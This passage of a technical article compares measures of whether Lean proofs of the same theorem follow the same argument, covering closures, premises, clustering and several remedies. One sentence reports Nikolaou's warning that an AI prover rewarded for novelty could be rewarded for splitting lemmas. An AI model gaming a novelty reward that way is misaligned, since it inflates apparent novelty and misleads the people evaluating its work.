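| Earth mover's distance on modules | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Tree edit distance on normal forms | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 3 |
| Compression of normal forms | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 3 |

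When proofs are compared by their closures, all three "same" proofs score perfectly, but different arguments also score high because even unrelated elementary proofs rest on thousands of the same basic constants. Comparing direct premises leaves a much wider gap between "same" and "similar" proofs, but the finer versions also score low.

The module measure has the narrowest range. Nikolaou attributes this to routine lemmas about casts and algebra, which dominate every proof's direct constants. He tried giving less weight to common lemmas, but that didn't help. Spreading the earth-mover mass over the whole closure restored the expected order of the averages for all three theorems, but all the scores then fell between 0.74 and 1.00.

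Nikolaou also grades the measures on ten properties, with half a point for partial success. Four are basic requirements: a measure must rate each proof as identical to itself, the order of comparison must not matter, distances must obey the triangle inequality, and renaming variables must not affect the result. Four others concern how a measure compares arguments: it should give two presentations of the same argument a similarity of at least 0.95, place a finer version of an argument closer to the original than any different argument, separate different arguments, and rank them in the expected order. The last two require the measure to be practical to compute and to apply to informal proofs as well.

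He then calculated the Spearman correlation between each measure's scores and his labels, ranking "same" and "finer" proofs equally for this calculation. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

| Measure | Properties (out of 10) | Correlation within theorems | Correlation with all theorems pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard on closures | 9 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Graph edit distance | 9 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
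| Jaccard on direct premises | 8 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Earth mover's distance on modules | 8.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Tree edit distance on normal forms | 7 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Compression of normal forms | 5 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

The property totals deserve less weight than they seem to. Lean's built-in equality scores 6 points, one more than compression, even though it treats all proofs of a theorem as equal. Small margins also affect the totals. Direct premises lose half a point partly because the two inductive proofs of Gauss's sum share 35 of 37 premises, a similarity of 0.946, just below the 0.95 that Nikolaou requires.

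The correlations are based on very little data, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.83 is not meaningful. Each theorem contributes only five or six comparisons, many with tied labels, and Nikolaou notes that values near 0.96 are close to the highest possible. He also calculated the correlations only after seeing the Lean results.

The drop from 0.91 to 0.52 for compression is more informative. Compression ranks the proofs of any one theorem well, but its scale varies between theorems. Two versions of the parity proof that the square root of 2 is irrational score only 0.20, while Goldbach's proof scores 0.55 against Euclid's. The pooled correlations matter more to a sorter using one cut-off for every theorem, and direct premises do better than closures on that measure.

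### Averages and individual proofs

The expected order holds for the averages but not for every proof. The next table gives the closure and direct-premise scores for all sixteen comparisons with a base proof, and a ceiling for each closure score. Two sets can't share more items than the smaller one contains, so their Jaccard similarity can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger.

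| Theorem | Proof | Label | Ceiling | Closures | Direct premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Euclid, lemma and corollary | Same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Primes | Euclid, finer | Finer | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Primes | Citing Mathlib's theorem | Similar | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Primes | Goldbach | Similar | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Primes | Furstenberg | Dissimilar | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Primes | Divergence of the sum of 1/p | Dissimilar | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
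| Square root of 2 | Parity, two lemmas | Same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Square root of 2 | Parity, finer | Finer | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Square root of 2 | Tennenbaum | Similar | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Square root of 2 | Counting factors of 2 | Similar | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Square root of 2 | Citing Mathlib's theorem | Dissimilar | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Gauss's sum | Induction by `Nat.rec` | Same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
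| Gauss's sum | Induction, finer | Finer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Gauss's sum | Pairing | Similar | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Gauss's sum | Hockey-stick identity | Dissimilar | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Gauss's sum | Bernoulli numbers | Dissimilar | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Goldbach's proof has a closure similarity of 0.88 to Euclid's, while the finer version of Euclid's own proof has only 0.71. Furstenberg's "dissimilar" proof also scores higher than the "similar" proof that cites Mathlib's theorem, and the hockey-stick proof scores higher than the pairing proof. These last two reversals don't appear in the averages because the other "dissimilar" proof of each theorem cites an advanced result and scores very low.

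Using direct premises corrects some of these errors and introduces others. Furstenberg's proof ranks well below Goldbach's, and the finer Euclid proof ranks well above both. But Tennenbaum's descent ranks above the finer version of the parity proof, and the pairing proof of Gauss's sum ranks below both "dissimilar" proofs.

In seven of the thirteen comparisons where the closures differ, the score is within about 0.02 of its ceiling. This means that one closure contains almost all of the other, so the score reflects little besides their relative sizes. For example, the proof from the divergence of the sum of 1/p scores only 0.33, yet its closure includes at least 97% of Euclid's. The pairing proof's closure, by contrast, is almost the same size as the base proof's, so its score of 0.57 reflects a real difference in what the two proofs use.

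For this reason, a sorter should record the sizes of both closures and the number of shared items along with the score. If the score is low but the larger closure contains nearly all of the smaller one, one proof usually uses a much larger part of the library. This is weaker evidence of a different route than a low score between closures of equal size.

### Choosing a cut-off

To sort proofs into routes, we need a cut-off score above which two proofs count as taking the same route. Suppose that "same" and "finer" proofs share the base proof's route and that "similar" and "dissimilar" proofs don't. The table above then contains six proofs that belong with their base and ten that don't. The next table shows the results of a strict and a lax cut-off for each measure.

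| Measure | Cut-off | Same-route proofs found (of 6) | False merges (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closures | 0.90 | 4 | None |
| Closures | 0.68 | 6 | 3: Goldbach, Furstenberg, hockey-stick |
| Direct premises | 0.65 | 4 | None |
| Direct premises | 0.29 | 6 | 3: Mathlib's theorem on primes, Goldbach, Tennenbaum |

The counts are the same for both measures, but on this evidence the mistakes from direct premises are milder. Two of the three proofs that closures merge wrongly are "dissimilar", while all three that direct premises merge wrongly are "similar". One of these last three merges is arguably correct, since the proof that cites Mathlib's theorem on primes relies on Euclid's argument.

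We could also require a pair to pass both lax cut-offs. That rule finds all six same-route proofs with only one false merge, Goldbach's. However, we chose the cut-offs by inspecting the same sixteen comparisons they classify. With two adjustable numbers and so few proofs, a good result is easy to get and is little evidence of how well the rule would work on another theorem.

The right cut-off differs even among these three theorems. For closures, a cut-off between 0.67 and 0.69 classifies every proof about the square root of 2 correctly, while Gauss's sum needs one between 0.75 and 0.94. No cut-off works for the primes, because the finer Euclid proof scores lower than Goldbach's. For direct premises, the primes need a cut-off between 0.39 and 0.69, Gauss's sum needs one between 0.27 and 0.30, and no cut-off works for the square root of 2.

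A fairer test uses a cut-off chosen without seeing these scores. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a system for checking whether mathematical results are new. The system compares the direct premises of Lean proofs, after removing those that come from Lean's basic modules or from the theorem's statement. It counts two proofs as the same if their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.5. Applied to Nikolaou's direct-premise scores, this cut-off finds four of the six same-route proofs and wrongly merges one other, Tennenbaum's. The comparison is approximate because Nikolaou filters premises differently.

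Porto's own test used five pairs of proofs, which Porto labelled before measuring. Two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational, one by divisibility and one by counting factors of 2, shared 5 of 18 premises, a similarity of 0.28. Two proofs of Gauss's sum shared none. Euclid's and Euler's proofs about primes scored exactly 0.50, because both formalisations called the same Mathlib theorem and only two premises remained after filtering. The other two pairs were controls, one comparing a proof with itself and the other comparing proofs of unrelated theorems.

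All five scores agree with Porto's labels, but most would do so under almost any cut-off. Porto concludes that only the pair about the square root of 2 reliably limits the cut-off, which should be above 0.28. The lax value of 0.29 in the table barely meets this limit.

Cut-offs tuned on carefully prepared proofs may not carry over to proofs written by AI systems either. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured the proof terms in 96 projects from OpenAI's collection. Their mix of steps differed from Mathlib's by 5.8 times as much as random samples of Mathlib differed from the rest of the library. After Aryal collapsed the output of automatic tactics, the difference was still at least 3.4 times as large. Aryal didn't control for subject matter, which may explain part of the gap.

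Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Differences like these should affect tree edit and compression distances most, since both depend on the form of the whole term. Their effect on lists of lemmas is unknown, so anyone grouping proofs should set the cut-off using labelled pairs from the same prover.

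### Single and complete linkage

Applying a cut-off to each pair of proofs separately can give conflicting results. Proof A may be close enough to B to be grouped together, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart. Clustering rules resolve such conflicts. The common bottom-up method, described in *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* (2025), starts with every proof in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. We stop merging when no two groups are similar enough to reach the cut-off.

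Linkage rules differ in how they measure the similarity of two groups of proofs. Single linkage uses the most similar pair with one proof from each group, complete linkage uses the least similar pair, and average linkage takes the mean over all such pairs. Under single linkage, two proofs end up in the same group whenever a chain of pairs connects them and each pair in the chain reaches the similarity cut-off. *A density-sensitive hierarchical clustering method* (2012) defines the rule this way. Under complete linkage, every pair in a group has to reach the cut-off.

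The closures in Nikolaou's checker show how this affects a borderline proof. The direct and lemma-based versions of Euclid's proof score 1.00 against each other, and each scores 0.75 against the finer version. Goldbach's proof scores 0.43 against the first two and 0.39 against the finer one. Furstenberg's proof scores at most 0.33 against any of the others. With a cut-off of 0.5, both rules produce three groups: Euclid's three versions, Goldbach's proof and Furstenberg's proof.

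With a cut-off of 0.40, single linkage adds Goldbach's proof to Euclid's group, because a score of 0.43 with one member is enough. Complete linkage keeps it out because its score with the finer version of Euclid's proof is only 0.39. If the batch contained only the other two versions, both rules would merge Goldbach's proof with them.

The subject-code measure gives a clearer example of a chain. The direct version of Euclid's proof has a similarity of 0.84 to the finer version. The finer version has a similarity of 0.78 to Goldbach's proof, partly because each cites a rewriting lemma that Nikolaou filed under logic. The direct version has a similarity of only 0.65 to Goldbach's proof. With a cut-off of 0.75, single linkage joins all three proofs through the finer version, while complete linkage leaves Goldbach's proof on its own.

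*Hausdorff clustering* (2008) calls this the chaining effect and notes that single linkage tends to produce elongated groups that are hard to interpret, while complete linkage produces compact ones. Under single linkage, one proof that falls between two routes can cause a false merge, and a large batch is more likely to contain such a proof. Complete linkage is more prone to false splits, because one unusually written proof can keep its group from merging with others of the same route. Complete linkage can also be sensitive to ties. If proof B is equally close to A and C, but A and C are too far apart to share a group, which one B joins may depend on the order in which the program considers the proofs.

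Jaccard distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if two proofs each have a similarity of at least s to a third, their similarity to each other is at least 2s − 1. With a closure cut-off of 0.90, two proofs linked through a third must have a similarity of at least 0.80. A cut-off of 0.68 lowers this minimum to 0.36. The direct-premise cut-off of 0.29 guarantees no similarity at all, so two proofs in the same single-linkage group might have no premises in common.

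The danger appears in Lean at the lax closure cut-off of 0.68. Single linkage puts Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs in one group with all three versions of Euclid's, because each scores at least 0.68 against the base version. Complete linkage would group all five only if Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs also scored at least 0.68 against each other and against the finer version.

At any cut-off, each complete-linkage group lies inside one single-linkage group, so complete linkage never gives fewer routes than single linkage. It makes sense to run both rules. If they produce the same groups, the choice of rule doesn't matter at that cut-off. If single linkage gives four routes and complete linkage gives seven, the proofs to read first are those in the single-linkage groups that complete linkage divides.

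## Why one argument is split into several groups

When complete linkage divides a group that single linkage keeps whole, the parts may be different routes or one route written in several ways. The second case, a false split, can happen when an author spells out a step, leaves the argument to the library, chooses another lemma that states the same fact, or works with a different version of Mathlib. Equivalent induction schemes, described earlier, can also cause it.

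### Moving a step into a lemma

Moving part of a proof into a separate lemma has little effect on how the proof is grouped, provided the sorter unfolds lemmas stated in the same file. The lemma adds a new name between the theorem and the facts behind it but leaves those facts unchanged. All three of Nikolaou's rearranged proofs have a closure similarity of 1.00 to their base, and their direct premises are almost as close.

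Comparing scripts gives a very different result. Nikolaou also measured how many tokens must change to turn one script into another. By this measure, the rearranged proof of Gauss's sum has a similarity of only 0.12 to its base, below the hockey-stick proof (0.22) and the proof with Bernoulli numbers (0.20). The base script has 32 tokens and the rearranged one has 153, and this difference in length alone limits their similarity to at most 0.21.

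### Spelling out a step

Granularity, the level of detail in a written argument, causes more trouble. The finer version of Euclid's proof uses the lemma `Finset.mul_prod_erase` to split one member off the product of S, while the base version cites a single lemma about divisibility. The finer version also spells out that no prime divides 1 because a divisor of 1 is at most 1 and a prime is at least 2.

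These changes are enough to put its closure score (0.71) below that of Goldbach's proof (0.88).

Comparing direct premises ranks these two proofs correctly, but for the square root of 2 it places Tennenbaum's descent (0.61) closer to the base parity proof than the finer parity proof is (0.38). Given the list sizes, the base proof shares about 57 of its 114 premises with the finer version and about 90 with Tennenbaum's. The overlap with Tennenbaum's proof is probably large because `nlinarith` does the algebra in both.

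In Gauss's sum, replacing `ring` with explicit rewriting lowers the direct-premise score to 0.30, but the closure score is still 0.94. The lemmas behind `ring` depend on the same basic facts about addition and multiplication that the explicit version cites, so both closures contain those facts. Comparing closures therefore works well for the change of tactic but badly for the expanded step in Euclid's proof, and the opposite is true of comparing direct premises.

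Lemma boundaries are largely a matter of choice. *REFACTOR* (2024) describes a machine-learning system that extracts new theorems from existing proofs in Metamath, another formal library. These new theorems could replace parts of the proofs for 14,092 of the library's 27,220 theorems, so more than half of the proofs could cite different lemmas while making the same arguments.

Nikolaou warns that if developers reward an AI prover for novelty, using a measure that depends on how finely a proof is divided into lemmas, they will also reward it for splitting lemmas.

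### Leaving the argument to the library

A citation proof is a short proof that relies mainly on a library theorem that already contains the argument. One of Nikolaou's proofs about primes cites `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, which gives a prime p ≥ n for any natural number n. Applying it to a number larger than every member of a finite set S gives a prime outside S. Mathlib proves that theorem by Euclid's argument, using n! instead of the product of the given primes.

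The citing proof's closure scores only 0.66 against Euclid's, again well below Goldbach's score. Comparing normal forms doesn't help, since the citing proof scores 0.46 and Goldbach's scores 0.62. Nikolaou describes citation as an extreme form of the granularity problem, because the argument is the same but is in someone else's lemma.

Mathlib contains much more extreme examples. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of each entry in the library with its length after replacing every reference by what it stands for, down to Lean's core. One theorem about integrable functions takes 9 tokens to write and about 2 × 10⁵⁴ terms when fully expanded, so a reader can learn almost nothing about the proof route from its source text alone.

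Nikolaou suggests flagging citation proofs by the size of their closure. This catches the proof from the divergence of the sum of 1/p, which has by far the largest closure of the seven proofs of that theorem. But it misses the proof that cites `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, which has the smallest.

A better sign is a cited theorem that almost implies the goal by itself. Nikolaou proposes automating his hand-made list of such theorems by having a tactic try to derive the goal from each candidate within a short time limit. When the sorter finds such a theorem, the remedy is to replace the citation with the library's proof of it and compare the result. The proof about primes would then include the least prime factor of n! + 1, which a reader can recognise as Euclid's idea.

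### How much of one closure lies inside another

The published figures show why the finer and citing proofs score so low. If two closures have a and b constants and a Jaccard similarity of J, the number of constants they share is

s = J(a + b)/(1 + J)

Euclid's proof has a closure of 5,435 constants and the finer version has 3,920. With J = 0.71, they share about 3,884, or 99% of the finer version's closure. Because the published score is rounded to two decimals, the true share could be from 98.7% to 99.5%. The same calculation for the citing proof gives about 3,620 of its 3,667 constants, also 99%.

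Both closures lie almost entirely inside that of Euclid's proof, so their low scores reflect the difference in size.

Most of the finer version's loss in similarity comes from roughly 1,550 constants that the original depends on and the finer version doesn't, probably because the lemmas it replaced depend on them. Nikolaou instead attributes the score to `Finset.mul_prod_erase`, which he says pulls in a different part of the library. But the finer closure has only about 20 to 50 constants that the original lacks, and adding those alone would have left the similarity at 0.99.

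### Dividing by the smaller closure

One fix is to divide the number of shared constants by the size of the smaller closure, so that a closure contained in another scores 1. The table shows this score for each proof about primes, compared with Euclid's base version.

| Proof | Closure | Shared with Euclid's (approx.) | Jaccard | Shared ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's, finer | 3,920 | 3,880 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
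| Citing Mathlib's theorem | 3,667 | 3,620 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Goldbach's | 6,145 | 5,420 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Divergence of the sum of 1/p | 16,247 | 5,380 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Furstenberg's | 5,842 | 4,640 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The repair raises both versions of Euclid's argument to 0.99, but it does the same for Goldbach's proof and the proof from the divergence of the sum of 1/p. Even Furstenberg's proof rises to 0.85, because all these proofs use many of the same basic constants.

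For the square root of 2, dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller closure makes the ranking worse. Jaccard similarity gives the finer parity proof 0.69 and Tennenbaum's proof 0.67. Dividing by the smaller closure gives them 0.86 and 0.99, because Tennenbaum's smaller closure lies almost entirely inside the parity proof's. For Gauss's sum, the same change raises the score of the proof with Bernoulli numbers from 0.24 to 0.99. Sorting proofs with this formula would avoid a few false splits but create many false merges.

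One proof can also contain most of another in a more useful sense. Nikolaou measured how much space a compression program saves on the direct version of Euclid's proof after processing another proof. In his own checker, it saves 90% after the finer version, 50% after Goldbach's proof and 53% after Furstenberg's. This clearly separates the finer version from the other two, but it is only one example with carefully written terms, and ordinary compression already ranked the finer version first on that example.

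### Comparing definitions and types

A more promising remedy is to compare the definitions and types used in each proof instead of the theorems it cites. An author who expands a step usually cites different theorems about the same objects. The more detailed version of Euclid's proof still concerns primes, products and divisibility, though it uses different lemmas to reach the contradiction.

Nikolaou calls this list the proof's vocabulary and compares proofs by the Jaccard similarity of their vocabularies. The finer version of Euclid's proof scores 0.82 and the citing proof scores 0.73, both above Goldbach's 0.57. For Gauss's sum, the version with explicit rewriting scores 0.62, higher than every proof by a different route. When he pooled all three theorems, vocabulary correlated with his labels at 0.81, the highest of any measure.

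A cut-off of 0.60, chosen after seeing these scores, would keep all six "same" and "finer" proofs with their base. The only others to join them would be the citing proof, which arguably belongs there, and Tennenbaum's. Tennenbaum's proof scores 0.85, well above the finer parity proof's 0.61, because both descents concern squares and inequalities between natural numbers. Comparing vocabulary is therefore a good second check on a suspected false split, but it can't distinguish two arguments about the same objects.

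### Unfolding the library's lemmas

A more thorough fix is to treat a lemma and its proof as interchangeable. If we replaced every cited lemma with its proof, then replaced the lemmas in that proof, and so on, it would no longer matter how authors had divided their proofs into lemmas. Nikolaou calls this "normalising through the library" and describes comparing a proof that cites a lemma with one that includes the lemma's argument in full as the main open technical problem.

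Replacing each lemma with its proof can make the text grow exponentially. If each proof uses the next lemma twice, ten layers produce 1,024 copies of the last lemma's proof. Aksenov and colleagues found that the expanded length of Mathlib's entries roughly doubles with each layer, and that the deepest entries have about 300 layers. The longest expansion has about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. These figures include expanded definitions and theorem statements. Unfolding only the proofs would produce less text, but Nikolaou considers even that infeasible for a library of Mathlib's size.

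A closure avoids this growth because it lists each constant only once, like the full expansion with all the repetition and order removed.

Even with unlimited memory, full unfolding might not put the two versions of Euclid's proof in the same group. It would replace the product lemma with Mathlib's proof of it, which may differ from the proof written out in the finer version. If Mathlib proved the lemma by induction on the set, for instance, the two expanded proofs would still differ at that step.

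Unfolding only one layer adds much less text. Aksenov and colleagues found that the median entry is roughly 50 to 120 tokens long at almost every depth. The sorter could start with the lemmas that appear in one proof's list but not the other's. If proof A cites a lemma and proof B cites the main facts in that lemma's own proof, the sorter would count the lemma and those facts as a match. This targets differences in granularity without unfolding the rest of the library. It still needs testing on labelled proofs, because one layer may be too few for some lemmas and too many for others.

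### One fact under two names

Two proofs can also differ because the library contains the same fact as two separate lemmas. If two proofs have the same ten premises, their similarity is 1. Replacing one premise in the second proof with an equivalent lemma lowers the similarity to 9/11 (0.82), and replacing three lowers it to 7/13 (0.54).

Leßmann, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search*, looked for such lemmas among 286,264 statements from Mathlib, Lean's core and Batteries, a library that extends the core. They couldn't use logical equivalence as the test, because any two proved theorems are both true and therefore equivalent. Gauss's sum, for example, is logically equivalent to the infinitude of primes.

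The program rewrites each statement into a standard form that ignores the order of the hypotheses and the direction of equations. It also unfolds a few definitions, for example, replacing "m divides n" with "n = m·k for some k". When two standard forms match, the program proves the statements equivalent without using either theorem, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

The program found 7,525 groups of matching statements, with 15,834 members, or about 5.5% of the collection. Some members are deliberate aliases or come from the same command. Leaving those out, Leßmann and colleagues counted 1,747 redundant proofs, meaning independent proofs of statements already proved in the library. Automatic rules labelled about half of these as deliberate variants, but nobody has checked the labels by hand.

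One pair of theorems, `Submodule.FG.exists_rTensor_fg_inclusion_eq` and `TensorProduct.eq_of_fg_of_subtype_eq`, comes from two different Mathlib files. Both state that if two tensors become equal in a large module, they already become equal in some finitely generated part of it. Leßmann and colleagues report that the two proofs present the same argument in different ways. A later proof could cite either theorem without changing its own route.

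Mathlib has a duplicate checker, but a sorter shouldn't rely on it. Of 1,742 pairs with independent proofs, it found 481, skipped 241 because of its filters and missed 1,020. Just over half of the missed pairs differ in the direction of an equation or another symmetric statement.

The remedy is to choose one name for each group of equivalent lemmas and substitute it for the others before comparing proofs. The sorter should do this for all 7,525 groups, including the deliberate variants. A library maintainer may have good reason to keep an equation in both directions, but the two lemmas still express the same fact.

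Pairing equivalent lemmas doesn't match a general lemma with its special case. The proof of Gauss's sum shown earlier cites `mul_add`, which covers many number systems, but `Nat.mul_add`, which covers only natural numbers, would also work. The program doesn't pair them because they aren't equivalent, and Leßmann and colleagues leave such cases to future work. A sorter could check whether one lemma follows from the other in a single step.

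Mathlib also keeps additive copies of many lemmas about multiplication. Li and colleagues explain that the `to_additive` command generates each copy as a separate theorem with its own proof term. For example, `Finset.sum_range_succ` is the additive copy of `Finset.prod_range_succ`. If one proof works with a sum and another turns it into a product, the two proofs may cite different versions of the lemma at the same step, so it makes sense to link the names.

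### Changes between library versions

Compiling every proof against one version of Mathlib prevents many false splits, but proofs collected over several months may not all compile against the same one. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive of formal mathematics that AI agents maintain, reports compiler failures in 44 of 59 projects, 58 of 91 and 100 of 143 during three successive upgrades to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib. A smaller update, between two release candidates of the same version, caused failures in 19 of 145. These figures count whole projects, so most of the individual proofs may have compiled unchanged.

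The archive's agents repair failed proofs, but a repaired proof may cite different lemmas from the original. For classification, it is better to extract the direct premises under the version the prover wrote the proof for, and then translate the names.

Mathlib provides part of the dictionary. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that most adjustments between versions are simple, such as renaming a theorem. When contributors rename something, they keep the old name for several months with a marker that points to the new one. A program can collect these markers and update the older lists. If the versions are further apart, it also needs the markers from versions in between.

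Some changes affect more than names. Baanen and colleagues point out that a new lemma can change what `simp` does, so an unchanged script can produce a different list of premises. Definitions can change too, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from ProofNet, a collection of formal theorem statements. The original version of one problem describes a perfect set through closures and cluster points, while a later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`, which gives a prover many more ready-made lemmas. Proofs of the two versions may cite very different facts even when a mathematician would describe their ideas in the same way.

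The sorter can measure how much of a difference comes from the library by compiling a few unchanged proofs under both versions and comparing each proof with itself, after translating the names. If these proofs score 0.85 on average, a score of 0.85 between two other proofs from different versions is no evidence of different routes. This check matters most for closures, because a change to any basic definition or lemma can alter the closure of every proof that depends on it.

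## Why different arguments are merged into one group

Most remedies for false splits make proofs look more alike, so they can also cause false merges. Comparing closures leaves little margin for avoiding both errors. Furstenberg's topological proof has a closure similarity of 0.70 to Euclid's proof, and the finer version of Euclid's proof has a similarity of 0.71 to the original.

### Shared infrastructure

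The proofs of Gauss's sum have the same problem. One of them replaces each number i in the sum with the binomial coefficient C(i, 1), which equals i. The hockey-stick identity then gives the total as C(n + 1, 2), which is n(n + 1)/2. This proof's closure similarity to the induction proof is 0.75, compared with 0.57 for Gauss's pairing argument.

Based on the closure sizes, the hockey-stick proof shares about 3,600 of the induction proof's 3,803 constants, and the pairing proof shares about 2,830. Most of these shared constants probably belong to Mathlib's basic arithmetic, so we can learn little about the ideas in either proof from the difference between the two counts.

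We can compare proofs of different theorems to see how much similarity comes from the library alone. Nikolaou compared all 120 such pairs among his Lean proofs, as well as the 51 pairs that share a theorem.

| Measure | Same theorem (average) | Different theorems (average) | Different theorems (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard on closures | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Jaccard on direct premises | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
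| Jaccard on vocabulary | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Earth mover's distance on modules | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

When compared by closure, proofs of different theorems are almost as similar on average as proofs of the same theorem. The highest score, 0.76, is between proofs of two different theorems, the one that cites Mathlib's theorem on primes and the finer induction proof of Gauss's sum. The first proof uses Euclid's argument but scores only 0.66 against Euclid's proof.

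These scores suggest a simple test, that a cut-off shouldn't merge proofs of unrelated theorems. The lax cut-offs of 0.68 for closures and 0.29 for direct premises fail, but Porto's cut-off of 0.5 for direct premises passes. The test needs no labels, because a sorter can take the unrelated proofs from the library. But it only sets a minimum, since proofs of the same theorem also share the objects in its statement.

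### Giving rare lemmas more weight

A common way to reduce the effect of shared infrastructure is inverse document frequency (IDF) weighting, which comes from text search. If n out of N proofs use a lemma, its weight is

w = log(N / n)

A lemma that every proof uses has weight 0, and rarer lemmas have larger weights. The weighted similarity of two proofs is the total weight of the lemmas they share divided by the total weight of all the lemmas that appear in either proof.

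Frequent citation is a reasonable sign that a Mathlib item is infrastructure. Li and colleagues found 69,580 citations of `Eq.refl`, the rule that everything equals itself, while the Chinese remainder theorem is not among the 100 most cited items. If N is their 308,129 declarations and the logarithm is natural, `Eq.refl` has a weight of about 1.5, and a lemma that only ten declarations cite has a weight of about 10.3.

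In Nikolaou's own checker, Euclid's proof cites five lemmas and Goldbach's cites six. They share only the two lemmas about least factors, so their unweighted similarity is 2/9, or 0.22. All five proofs in the checker cite those two lemmas, so both lemmas have weight 0 and the weighted similarity is also 0. Weighting likewise lowers the similarity between Euclid's proof and Furstenberg's from 0.15 to 0.

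But the weighting also lowers the similarity of Euclid's proof to its finer version, from 0.50 to 0.15. The three small lemmas in the finer version appear in no other proof, so they receive the largest possible weight, even though they only spell out a routine step. IDF weighting therefore reduces false merges but risks more false splits.

The weights should also be computed from the whole library rather than the batch. If 90 of 100 generated proofs follow Euclid, his characteristic lemmas will be common in the batch, and computing the weights from it would leave those lemmas with almost no weight.

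Nikolaou's subject-area measure compares how proofs draw on Mathlib's modules. He tried adding IDF weighting and removing bookkeeping modules at the same time. He also tried computing the measure over the whole closure. The table gives the average similarity to the base proof, first for "similar" proofs and then for "dissimilar" ones.

| Theorem | Original measure | With IDF weighting | Over the whole closure |
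|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many primes | 0.82 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| Square root of 2 | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
| Gauss's sum | 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.77 |

Nikolaou credits only the closure version with restoring the expected order, but by these averages the weighting restored it for all three theorems too.

His verdict is easier to understand for Furstenberg's proof, because neither change helps to separate it from Euclid's. The weighting raises their similarity from 0.61 to 0.82, almost level with Goldbach's 0.83. The closure version raises it further, to 0.91, above the 0.84 for the finer version of Euclid's proof.

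### Ideas built inside the proof

The subject-area measure misses the topology in Furstenberg's proof because Nikolaou defined it from scratch. The proof uses no constants at all from Mathlib's topology modules. A definition of this kind could look like this in Lean:

```
def FOpen (U : Set ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ x ∈ U, ∃ b : ℤ, 0 < b ∧ ∀ k : ℤ, x + b * k ∈ U
```

A set U is open here if each of its members lies in a whole arithmetic progression inside U. Unfolding this definition, `FOpen`, leaves only sets, integers, order, addition and multiplication, and a list of these names would fit many elementary proofs about numbers.

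With the hand-assigned codes in Nikolaou's own checker, Furstenberg's proof has a subject-area similarity of only 0.41 to Euclid's, well below Goldbach's 0.65.

It therefore makes sense to unfold the lemmas in a file but keep a separate record of its definitions. The names of definitions won't match between proofs, so the sorter should compare what the proofs establish about them. Defining a topology in Mathlib requires proving that the whole space, the intersection of any two open sets, and the union of any family of open sets are all open. If a file proves these facts about `FOpen`, or an automatic tactic can prove them, the sorter can record that the proof constructs a topology.

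Comparing vocabulary also helps in this case. Furstenberg's proof scores only 0.20 against Euclid's, compared with 0.82 for the finer version. It also has no type classes in common with Euclid's proof, while the other five proofs about primes have the same ones as Euclid's.

### Automation that hides the key step

Automatic tactics can also make different arguments look alike. Here are two proofs that n² and n are both even or both odd:

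```
theorem by_induction (n : ℕ) : n * n % 2 = n % 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    have h : (n + 1) * (n + 1) = n * n + 2 * n + 1 := by ring
    omega

theorem by_neighbours (n : ℕ) : n * n % 2 = n % 2 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
  have h : n * (n + 1) = n * n + n := by ring
  omega
```

The first proof shows that moving from n to n + 1 changes the parity of both n² and n. The second uses the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so n(n + 1) = n² + n is even. Both then expand a product with `ring` and finish with `omega`, a decision procedure for linear statements about whole numbers.

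Suppose `ring` and `omega` add the same 40 theorems to each proof's premise list. The induction scheme isn't a theorem, so it doesn't count as a direct premise, and the two lists differ only in `Nat.even_mul_succ_self`. Their similarity is then 40/41, or about 0.98.

If we replace the 40 theorems with the names of the two tactics and record the induction scheme, each signature has three main entries. The proofs share `ring` and `omega` but differ in the induction scheme, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.50. Leaving the two tactics out of the comparison lowers the similarity to 0. A sorter can record tactic names but shouldn't count them towards the similarity of two routes.

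Nikolaou's proofs of Gauss's sum show the effect with real premise lists. Judging by the scores, the proof with Bernoulli numbers uses 31 of the 37 direct premises in the base induction proof, while the finer induction proof uses only 12. Jaccard similarity partly corrects for the length of the Bernoulli proof's list, but the two proofs still get nearly the same score, 0.27 and 0.30.

The Bernoulli proof also shares 62 direct premises with Tennenbaum's proof about the square root of 2. Their direct-premise score of 0.37 is the highest between different theorems. The two arguments have nothing obvious in common, so the overlap probably comes from automated algebra.

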